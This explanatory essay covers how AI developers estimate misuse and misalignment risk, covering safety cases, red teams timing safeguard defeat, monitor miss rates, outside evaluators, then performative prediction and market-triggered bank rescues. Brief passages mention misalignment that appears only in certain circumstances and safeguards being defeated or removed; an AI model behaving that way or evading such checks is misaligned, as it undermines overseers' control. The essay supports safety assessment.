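In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Estimates of misuse risk should differ between the two because of these safeguards, even though a capability threshold that ignores safeguards should give the same result for both.

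A model's risk depends on who has access to it as well as on its safeguards. Suppose a company offers a guarded version to 10 million people, of whom 1 in 100,000 wants to cause serious harm. If the safeguards fail against 1% of these 100 malicious users, one gets dangerous help. If the company offers an unguarded version to 10,000 people with the same proportion of malicious users, the expected number who get dangerous help is 0.1. Opening the unguarded version to a million people would raise that number to 10 without any change to the model or its safeguards. An estimate for "the unguarded version" therefore means little unless it specifies who has access.

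Anthropic has used restricted access and technical safeguards at different times. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. General release came in June, when the company had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. It would have been a mistake to apply a risk estimate for the limited access in February to access by the general public, or the reverse.

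Some risks are much the same for both configurations. A thief who stole the underlying model would presumably get the same abilities whichever version Anthropic had offered to the public. Other risks come from Anthropic's own use of its models. The August assessment of misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use. Researchers who test Fable 5 through its public service can learn how well the public safeguards work, but not how closely Anthropic supervises the models its staff use.

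### A safety case that includes a promise

A developer that relies on safeguards has to argue that they will keep working after release. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the expected harm added by the assistant does not exceed a set threshold, T. The case covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

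The developer estimates the harm with an uplift model, which subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant from the risk with the guarded assistant:

uplift = R(guarded assistant) − R(no assistant).

Each risk has the form

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. Experts estimate a, D, f and the chance of success without the assistant. They use tests of the unguarded model to estimate how much it would help.

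To measure the safeguards, the developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to defeat them and records how long this takes. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards delay a malicious user without otherwise changing what the user does. If a task takes 10 weeks with the unguarded assistant and the safeguards add another 10, a user who faces the safeguards has the same chance of success after 20 weeks as a user without them has after 10.

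Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year and each gives up after 20 weeks. Without the assistant, 1% succeed. With the unguarded assistant, 2% would succeed within 10 weeks and 5% within 20. The safeguards use up 10 of the 20 weeks, so 2% succeed with the guarded assistant. The safeguards therefore reduce the uplift from four expected extra successes a year to one.

This estimate holds only as long as the safeguards cost users that much time, and they may get weaker when far more people start looking for flaws in them. The developer therefore adopts three policies:

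1. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. It keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is in use.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed T, it corrects the problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant.

The conclusion depends partly on the last policy, the promise to respond. Clymer and colleagues argue that the risk forecast for one month ahead is below T, and that the developer can reduce a growing risk within a month. Without that promise, the argument would cover only the coming month and could not justify an open-ended release.

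There is little evidence that the promise will be kept. Clymer and colleagues cite the policies themselves as evidence that developers will act within a month. They cite the developer's commitments as evidence that the safeguards will stay in place, and add that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. But the developer could remove them, and its own commitments are the only evidence that it won't.

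This is reasonable for a hypothetical developer, which is assumed to follow its policies, but a real company would have to show that it would follow them. The promise lowers the estimated risk enough to permit the release, but once customers depend on the product, the promise becomes more expensive to keep. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release, as in fire drills. A company that had restored a failed safeguard within nine days in three surprise drills would have much better evidence than a sentence in a policy, though drills would not show whether it would give up revenue to keep the promise.

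### How fast the response has to be

Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month limit by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed T, because the novices in their scenario need a long time to complete an attempt. A developer that responds within a month would therefore have about two months to notice the failure. This result depends on their example figures and on the assumption that the failure doesn't lead more people to make attempts. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and leave open how to handle harms that someone could cause within days.

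A simpler calculation shows how the starting level matters. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.6 of the threshold and doubles every 8 weeks. It reaches the threshold after t weeks, where

0.6 × 2^(t/8) = 1, so t = 8 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 5.9 weeks.

The developer must detect and correct the rise in less than 5.9 weeks in total. If the correction takes a month, about 11 days are left for detection. If the developer tests only once every four weeks, the risk could start rising just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. By the time the correction took effect, the risk would be more than 20% over the threshold.

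The time available shrinks quickly as the starting risk or its growth increases:

| Risk now, as a share of the threshold | Weeks left if risk doubles every 8 weeks | Weeks left if risk doubles every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The calculation can also be turned around to find the level at which a developer has to act. If detection and response take L weeks in total and the risk doubles every d weeks, the developer must start when the risk is no higher than

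T × 2^(−L/d).

For a developer that needs 8 weeks to act, the alarm level is half the threshold if the risk doubles every 8 weeks and a quarter if it doubles every 4. Two companies with identical models and the same threshold may need different alarm levels if one is slower to act. Staff cuts in the team that repairs safeguards would be a reason to lower the alarm level, even if the model had not changed.

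AI itself may also shorten the time available. Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that using AI for research could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to develop, test and implement safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In the calculation, d would fall while L stayed the same.

### Brakes, valves and promises

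One argument for counting safeguards in a risk estimate is that engineers assess every system with its safeguards. A car's safety rating, for example, assumes that the car has brakes. If nobody will ever run a model without its safeguards, an estimate that leaves them out may not reflect the actual danger. A company that got no credit for safeguards would also have less reason to improve them. Anthropic's policy accordingly calls for an estimate of the risk that remains after its protective measures.

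The reply is right about safeguards that exist and work, but a promise to respond later is different. An inspector can test a boiler's safety valve before anyone lights the boiler, and the valve opens automatically when the pressure reaches a set level. A promise to withdraw a model depends on managers, who must weigh perhaps uncertain evidence against the sales they would lose by interrupting the service. They may well withdraw it, and the training pauses in August and September 2026 are evidence that developers sometimes accept such costs.

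Other industries also rely on promises about future conduct. An aircraft's safety depends partly on the airline maintaining it for decades. Aviation regulators accept the airline's promise to do so because maintenance is compulsory, inspectors check the records, and an aircraft that misses maintenance can lose permission to fly.

Anthropic's commitment about its safeguards is looser. When it describes a protective measure in a risk report, it promises to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This flexibility is useful because a company should be able to replace a monitoring system with a better one without waiting for permission. But the safety case depends on the safeguards staying in place or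 improving, which a promise to keep them or report changes does not guarantee. With up to six months between reports, a risk that doubled every 8 weeks could grow more than ninefold before outsiders learned of the change.

### Stating what an estimate assumes

A developer can make its estimate less dependent on later decisions by giving figures for several levels of access and supervision. For the more reliable model in the earlier example, which does harm in 1 of every 40,000 tasks, the company could publish this table of expected undetected harmful acts per year:

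| Sensitive tasks a year | Monitors miss 10% | Monitors miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Managers could then see how expanding the model's use would change the risk before they approved it. The figures furthest from current practice would be the least reliable, because the table assumes that the model behaves the same way however much access it has. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August assessment is that some forms of context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances, may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A model given new powers may meet circumstances that its testers never tried. A company could address this by expanding access in stages and updating its estimate of the rate of harm at each stage.

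For safety cases that rely on a later response, the developer could publish one estimate with the response and one without it. Suppose a risk of 0.6 would stay there if the company responded as promised, but would otherwise double every 8 weeks. After 16 weeks, the two figures are 0.6 and 2.4. Since Clymer and colleagues define T as expected harm, the company can weight the figures by the probability p that it keeps its promise. The result is within the threshold if

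0.6p + 2.4(1 − p) ≤ 1,

which requires p to be at least 78%. Readers who doubted that the company would act could then reach their own conclusion without disputing its technical estimates. The drawback is that the company would have to put a number on its own reliability, or leave readers to guess one.

An estimate should also expire when the conditions it assumes no longer hold. METR (2026) applied a similar rule to documents when it reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It tied its review to the 11 February version, reviewed a 3 March version separately, and promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. A developer could apply the same rule to its practices, so that an assessment would lapse if the number of sensitive tasks doubled, the model gained access to a new kind of system, or staff stopped reviewing some of the model's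 work.

Anthropic's current policy only partly covers this. Between regular reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed. This requirement clearly covers a more dangerous new model, but it may not cover a large expansion in the use of an old one. Expiry rules would cover that expansion but would require more frequent assessments. A company would also have to measure the total change since the last full assessment. Otherwise, it could expand use by 50% at a time and never reach the limit.

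### Checking that developers keep their promises

Companies already check some of their own promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for testing its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to find at least as many serious flaws as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic made the comparison itself and also runs the bounty that served as the standard. A less generous bounty would attract fewer participants and be easier to match. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an outside judge would make the result more convincing.

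Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports do not always agree with them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only a document can judge whether the stated safeguards would be sufficient, but they have to trust the company that its staff have switched them on.

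More recent arrangements could let evaluators check this directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, such as of customer data. With this access, they could compare the monitoring described in a risk report with the monitoring in use, or time a response drill. Six people cannot watch every internal use of a model, so they would have to rely on samples and logs, and might still have missed filters that were off on a contractor's platform.

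Evaluators can expose a broken promise but cannot enforce it. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for supplementing its policy with a weaker compliance framework that, he says, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility. Detailed rules could indeed stop a company from improving its safeguards quickly, but a binding rule could be much simpler. It could require a company to return a model to the access and supervision covered by its last valid assessment whenever evaluators found that the company had gone beyond them.

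## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists argued about self-defeating forecasts long before computer scientists did. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, wrote a thesis on whether anyone could forecast the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that he thought this was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, though many of his contemporaries hoped to do it with new statistical methods. He reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome. He saw this as a basic difference between predicting society and predicting nature.

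Suppose wheat will sell for $240 a tonne next year if nobody publishes a forecast. An economist publishes that figure, farmers plant more wheat to profit from the high price, and the price falls to $180. If the economist had anticipated this and published $180, farmers would have planted less, and the price would have been $210. Each correction causes a new reaction, which is why Morgenstern thought that publishing a forecast necessarily made it invalid.

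### A forecast that survives publication

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a 1954 paper on prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year in a paper on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones, which can change events. In the wheat example, the price after publication is $300 minus half the forecast. The correct private forecast is $240, but the correct public one is $200, because publishing it leads to a price of $200. An economist who knows how farmers react can therefore publish a forecast that comes true.

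Simon's argument that such a forecast exists can be drawn on a square. The horizontal axis is the share of the vote that a pollster forecasts for a candidate, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical axis is the share she then gets. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast equals the result. A line drawn from the left side to the right shows the result that follows each forecast. She cannot get less than 0%, so the line starts on or above the diagonal. She cannot get more than 100%, so it ends on or below the diagonal. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

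The line can be drawn without lifting the pencil only if the result changes continuously with the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The company with a limit of 10 incidents doesn't meet this condition. Its line stays at 15 until the forecast reaches 10, then drops to 5, so it never meets the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result. Regulators who intervene when a market price falls below a set level can create the same kind of gap.

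Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no efficient method for finding them. To find one, the economist has to know how farmers react to the forecast, which may be harder to learn than the price itself.

More than one possible forecast of an election may come true if published, as with the forecasts of how much programming an AI model would do. Simon studied bandwagon effects, where voters join the candidate who is ahead, and underdog effects, where they rally to the one behind. Suppose a candidate gets 52% of the vote if the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 1.5 points to her result, except that 30% of voters will always support her and 30% never will. Forecasts of 30%, 46% and 70% would then each come true. A pollster who knew this could choose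 the winner and still forecast the result correctly.

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) advise election forecasters not to model voters' reactions, even if doing so would make forecasts more accurate. They would rather keep forecasts simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters.

### Models that change their own data

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Developers usually train a model on past cases and assume that future cases will come from the same distribution. In their framework, the distribution can depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ.

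A loss function measures how bad each prediction is, for example by squaring its error. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on cases from distribution D. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model appears twice because it makes the predictions and also affects the cases. This leads to two definitions of a good model. A stable model, θ_S, is the best model for the data that result from its own use:

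θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

An optimal model, θ_O, has the lowest performative risk:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

Analysts can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and seeing whether any other model would have done better on those data. To check whether it is optimal, they would have to know what data every other model would have produced if it had been used instead.

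The two definitions agree in the wheat example because a forecast of $200 is exactly right, so no other forecast can have a smaller error. They can disagree when outcomes are partly unpredictable, because people may be easier to predict under one model than under another.

### A bank that adds to its own defaults

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the bank cannot tell its customers apart and gives them all the same forecast, p. The share who default is

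q = 0.1 + 0.6p.

The squared error is (1 − p)² for a customer who defaults and p² for one who repays, so the performative risk is

PR(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p².

If the share of defaults were fixed at q, the best forecast would be q. A stable forecast must therefore equal the share of defaults that results from it, so p = 0.1 + 0.6p, which gives 25%. But the performative risk, which is the expected loss when the forecast affects defaults, rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so the optimal forecast is 0.

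| Forecast | Customers who then default | Average squared error after the change | Average squared error on old records, where 25% defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.138 | 0.210 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.300 | 0.750 |

The last column shows why a bank that forecasts 25% may never find the better forecast. If its analysts test a forecast of 0 on their records, the average error rises from 0.188 to 0.250, so they reject it. But those records come from customers who were paying the higher interest rate.

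Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ, when model φ is already in use, into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part depends on learning, or how well the new model fits current conditions. The second depends on steering, or how much the new model improves its fit by changing those conditions. For a forecast of 0, the first part is 0.25 and the second is −0.15, so the total is 0.10. Ordinary testing measures only the first part.

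The optimal forecast is also inaccurate, because the bank forecasts no defaults and 10% of customers default. The stable forecast of 25% is exactly right, but it comes with a default rate of 25% instead of 10%.

### When retraining settles down

When a model's predictions get worse because the world has changed, developers usually retrain it on newer data. If the bank starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains every year, it sees 10% of customers default and raises its forecast to 10%. The default rate then rises to 16%, 19.6% and 21.8% in the following years, gradually approaching 25%. Every update improves the fit to the latest records, but the average error on new customers climbs from 0.100, the lowest possible, towards 0.188.

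The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model under three conditions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out with a proof:

- The loss is strongly convex. As the parameters change, it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so each set of data has one clear best model.
- The loss is smooth in the data. Its slope changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit.
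- The world is not too sensitive to the model. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one into the other.

After k rounds of retraining, the model's distance from the stable one satisfies

‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖.

In the bank example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so each year the gap shrinks to 60% of its previous size. It goes from 25 points to 15, then 9, then 5.4, which matches the sequence of forecasts.

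If any one of these conditions fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose wheat farmers reacted three times as strongly, so that the price was $500 minus one and a half times the forecast. A forecast of $200 would still come true, but trial and error would not lead to it. An economist who published $210 would see a price of $185. If the economist then used each year's price as the next year's forecast, the next two prices would be $222.50 and $166.25, each further from $200 than the one before.

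Developers might accept a stable model if they knew it was close to the optimal one. The 2020 paper also showed that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the bank, L is 1, so the limit is 0.6, or 60 percentage points, while the actual distance is 25 points. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the stable and optimal models can be far apart even when people respond to the model in simple ways.

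### Accurate forecasts without continuity

The condition on sensitivity excludes many practical decisions. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off. Near the cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can have a large effect because it can determine whether a student gets help.

Perdomo's 2025 result covers these cases. It concerns calibration, which means that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A stricter version, multicalibration, also requires this within each of many groups, such as students from one district. Perdomo proved that forecasters can always find multicalibrated predictions efficiently if outcomes lie within a bounded range and predictions may change the outcomes but not the information they are based on. The result therefore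 covers a school that predicts from students' past grades, but not a lender whose applicants rearrange their finances to get better scores.

The method uses a tally of past errors (outcome minus forecast). Before each new forecast, the forecaster computes the tally for every possible value of the forecast, for example by giving more weight to errors from earlier forecasts close to that value. If the tally is positive even at the highest value, past forecasts were too low, and the forecaster gives the highest value. If it is negative even at the lowest value, the forecaster gives the lowest. Otherwise, the tally must be zero at some value in between, and the forecaster gives that value.

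This is Simon's pencil argument again, except that the line is now the forecaster's own tally. That tally is continuous because the forecaster chose weights that change smoothly, so the argument holds even if the world's response to the forecast jumps.

The final predictor has to use chance. It keeps every rule the forecaster used and picks one at random for each new case. In the incident example, the analysts could toss a coin each year to choose between forecasting 10 and 10.01. A forecast of 10 leads to 15 incidents, while a forecast of 10.01 triggers the safeguards and leads to 5. Over many years, the forecasts and the number of incidents both average about 10.

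The forecast is still off by about 5 every year. Anyone who separated the years with a forecast of 10 from those with 10.01 would notice this, but the algorithm Perdomo works through guarantees accuracy only on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. The coin also decides whether the company adds safeguards, which was hardly the purpose of its policy, although there can be good reasons to randomise a decision.

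"Efficiently" is also a technical term here, meaning that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts whose outcomes the forecaster has seen. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many forecasts. This is practical for a school system with thousands of students, but an AI developer that forecasts incidents once a year would need decades to see enough outcomes.

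### Calibrated but useless

Perdomo warns that calibrated predictions are often undesirable. In one example, an event's true probability is 1 percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point lower when the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast matches the true probability, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average and passes the calibration tests.

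The average squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, the same as giving a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss. If the forecast were always 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the average error would be 0.01. The calibrated forecasts have almost the largest error possible in this example. This is consistent with the paper's more general result that multicalibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are stable when the loss is squared error, since a stable forecast can be far from optimal, as in the bank example.

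Minimising the error does not guarantee a good outcome either. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 100% also has an average error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a loan default, one of the two optimal forecasts leads almost everyone to default and the other almost no one. To favour one, the forecaster has to build that preference into the loss function, for example by penalising each default, and the model is then no longer optimised only for prediction.

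### What a good track record proves

Assessors often point to accurate forecasts as evidence that they understand what they are assessing. This is good evidence when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of earthquake aftershocks, which predictions do not affect. A seismologist with a long record of accurate forecasts probably understands aftershocks.

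The bank that forecasts 25% has an equally good record, but the record shows only that its forecasts are consistent with its own interest rates. An auditor who compared it with a bank that forecasts 0% would find the first bank perfectly calibrated and the second wrong every year, even though the first has 150 more defaults per 1,000 customers. If the auditor's approval depended on calibration, the second bank would have to change its forecasts, and its customers would be worse off.

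The same applies to an AI developer that forecasts misuse incidents and sets its safeguards accordingly. Accurate forecasts do not show that the safeguards were right, but they are still useful, because a developer whose forecasts keep failing may have misjudged its model or its own response.

A poor forecasting record can mislead too, since a forecast may fail because people acted on it. Fybish and Susnjak warn that the public can lose trust in pandemic forecasts for this reason.

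Estimates for each possible decision, such as 15 incidents without safeguards and 5 with them, are less certain than a track record, but they bear directly on whether the decision was good.

### Learning the effect of a forecast in advance

The simplest case is a yes-or-no prediction that affects only the person it concerns. For each kind of student, a school needs two numbers: the chance of graduating if the model predicts graduation, and the chance if it predicts dropping out. Suppose these are 60% and 80%, with the second higher because students predicted to drop out get extra help.

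If the school wants the most accurate predictions, it should predict that these students will graduate, which is wrong 40% of the time. Predicting that they will drop out is wrong 80% of the time because the help works, but the school should predict this if it wants the most graduates. With these two error rates, it can work out the best prediction for either aim. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe Kim and Perdomo's general form of this result. For each person, the developer compares two possible predictions across two possible outcomes, which requires evaluating the loss only four times.

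Finding both numbers is difficult. If one model has made all the past predictions, it has given every student with the same record the same prediction. The school then has no data on similar students who got the other prediction, so it cannot tell what difference that prediction would have made. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a lack of coverage. A method called "predicting from predictions" treats the model's past predictions as an input alongside each person's other data, but Fybish and Susnjak note that it assumes the data are enough to identify the causal effect. The school might have suitable data if it changed models at some point and nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

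An institution can also leave some people outside the model's influence. A hospital that uses predictions to prevent readmissions could give a hold-out group standard care, whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes would show how many patients return without the extra follow-up. Fybish and Susnjak point out the ethical problem that some of those patients would miss care that could have helped them.

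When predictions are numbers on a scale, developers can try several models, fit a curve to the responses and use it to choose the best model. Suppose the bank has tried forecasts of 20% and 30% and seen 22% and 28% of customers default. A straight line through these points gives 10% defaults at a forecast of 0, which is correct if the line continues. But suppose the bank cannot charge a lower interest rate than it does at a forecast of 15%. Defaults then never fall below 19%, so a forecast of 0 has an average error of 0.19, slightly worse than the stable forecast's 0.188.

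Kehrenberg and colleagues call this kind of mistake misspecification error, which arises when the true response is not among the curves the developer considered. More data at 20% and 30% would not reduce it. One remedy is to consider a range of responses close to the best guess and choose the model that does best in the worst case. The developer must then decide how wide to make the range, and a wide range may lead to a very cautious model.

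Another method needs only a limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. Suppose the bank knows that each extra point in its forecast changes defaults by at most 0.6 points. On its current records, a forecast of 90% would have an average error of 0.61. Moving from 25% to 90% could change defaults by at most 39 points, which could lower the error to 0.22 at best. That is still worse than the current 0.188, so the bank can rule out a forecast of 90% without overcharging anyone. A forecast of 0 would have an error between 0.10 and 0.40 by the same calculation, so it may be worth trying. The method works only if the limit of 0.6 is right, and the bank would need evidence for that too.

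Many studies instead assume a rule for people's behaviour. Under the most common rule, known as strategic classification, people change their data whenever they gain more from a better score than they lose by making the change. This is plausible for an applicant who pays off a credit card before asking for a loan. But the basic version assumes people know the model's exact parameters, which companies usually keep private. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it more realistic that people know the model only roughly, and say existing work on this case is inconclusive.

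### What researchers have tested outside simulation

Researchers have tested few of these methods on people. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and found that many of the proposed algorithms had been demonstrated only on theoretical models or synthetic data. As of February 2026, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had deployed a series of models and recorded the distribution each one produced.

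In most experiments, researchers take a real set of records, such as loan applications, and add an invented rule for how people react to the model. If an algorithm does well, the experiment shows that it works when people follow the rule, but not whether real people follow it. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite two studies that used real data, one of them on predictions in Wisconsin's public schools. Neither study was mainly about performative prediction, and their data are not public.

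One practical reason for this is that researchers see only the effects of the models they use, and trying a deliberately different model on borrowers or students may be expensive or unethical. Another is that people take time to react. Traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a developer who has to learn from real use while people adapt slowly.

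The methods are therefore easiest to test where feedback is fast and mistakes do little harm, as in traffic, but a traffic forecaster may not need them. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a navigation service could instead train on its large store of data from past journeys, or offer drivers several routes and let them choose at random.

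## Bank rescues and bonds triggered by market prices

A bank's share price is a forecast of what the bank will be worth to its owners, and supervisors have long wanted to act on it. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) explain in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that prices are appealing because markets pool what many people know, sometimes so well that orange juice futures appear to predict the weather better than the US National Weather Service. Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued that very many people with money at risk set bank prices almost continuously, and that supervisors can get these prices at almost no cost.

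American supervisors already make substantial use of market prices. One proposal would go further and require banks to issue subordinated debt regularly. Holders of these bonds are repaid only after other creditors, so the price should fall early when a bank is in trouble. Min (2015) writes in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* that policymakers increased their reliance on markets after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, even though markets had not prevented the build-up of risk.

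Traders know that supervisors are watching the bank's share price. If traders expect a rescue, they pay more for the shares, and the price then reflects the expected rescue as well as the bank's health.

### Triggers with no consistent price, or two

Suppose a supervisor rescues any bank whose price is below 100, and a rescue adds 20 to the bank's value. One such bank would be worth 90 without a rescue. If it trades at 90, the supervisor rescues it and it is worth 110, so the price was too low. If it trades at 110, the supervisor does not rescue it and it is worth 90, so the price was too high.

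Traders cannot settle on a price in between. A price of 100 would be correct if the bank had a 50% chance of a rescue, but the rule allows no rescue at 100. Even if the supervisor tossed a coin at that price, 100 would be correct only for a bank worth exactly 90. A bank worth 85 would need a 75% chance of a rescue, and the supervisor cannot tell the two banks apart when both trade at 100.

Now suppose the supervisor's action lowers the bank's value by 20, for example by forcing it to sell assets cheaply. A bank worth 110 without intervention can trade at 110, and the supervisor does nothing. It can also trade at 90, because the supervisor then acts and reduces its value to 90.

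| Value without any action | Consistent price if the action adds 20 | Consistent price if the action removes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 50 |
| 90 | None | 70 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 or 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 130 |

If the supervisor's action helps, no price is consistent for banks worth at least 80 but less than 100, and if it hurts, two prices are consistent for banks worth at least 100 but less than 120. Both problems affect banks near the threshold, where the supervisor's decision is hardest.

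### What a supervisor can infer from a price

A supervisor who can interpret a price can sometimes do better than an automatic rule. In Bond and colleagues' model, traders know exactly what a bank would be worth without intervention. The supervisor sees only the price and an estimate of that value from the supervisor's own sources. The estimate's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −κ and κ. Intervening is costly, so the supervisor wants to intervene only if the bank's value without help is below a cut-off. Intervention adds no more value to a healthier bank than to a weaker one. Traders set the price at the bank's expected value, allowing for the chance of intervention.

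Suppose the cut-off is 100, the benefit of a rescue is 20, and traders expect the supervisor to help every bank below the cut-off. A price of 110 could then mean either that the bank is worth 90 and will be rescued, or that it is worth 110 and needs no help. An estimate of the bank's value without a rescue distinguishes the two cases if it is never wrong by more than 8 points, because it will be at most 98 in the first case and at least 102 in the second. If the error can reach 15 points, an estimate of 100 fits both.

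Bond and colleagues prove that the supervisor can make the right decision every time only if κ is less than half of what intervention adds at the cut-off. In this example, that limit is 10 points. When κ is small enough, correct decisions are the only possible outcome, but when it is just under the limit, mistakes are also possible. For example, if traders expect the supervisor to rescue some banks slightly above the cut-off, they bid up those banks' shares until the prices match those of slightly weaker banks. The supervisor can then no longer distinguish the two groups and does rescue some of the healthier banks.

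A supervisor who watches share prices may intervene too often, because shares gain more and more from each improvement in the bank's prospects. One who watches bond prices may intervene too rarely, because a bond's value levels off as full repayment becomes likely.

In the example, no set of prices is consistent once κ exceeds 10. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some banks because they would lose money. The traders in this model know everything about the bank, so the failure comes entirely from how little the supervisor knows. Market prices therefore cannot replace bank examinations.

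Bond and colleagues prove that when an action lowers a bank's value, the only outcome is the correct one, however poor the supervisor's own information is. The last column of the table differs because the table assumes an automatic trigger. A supervisor can work out that a bank trading at 90 because traders expect a harmful action must be worth 110 without the action, and so has no reason to act. Traders know this, so the price of 90 cannot last.

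There is some evidence that prices behave as the model assumes when intervention helps. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that the bonds of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination ratings. Investors apparently expected supervisors to make the banks fix their problems. Other studies found only a weak link between a bank's risk and its bond prices when government support was more likely.

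### A central bank that follows forecasts of its own success

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, had already found this difficulty in a proposal that a central bank adjust interest rates until private forecasters predict inflation at the bank's target. They showed that a strict version is typically inconsistent with rational expectations, that is, with forecasts that correctly allow for the bank's response.

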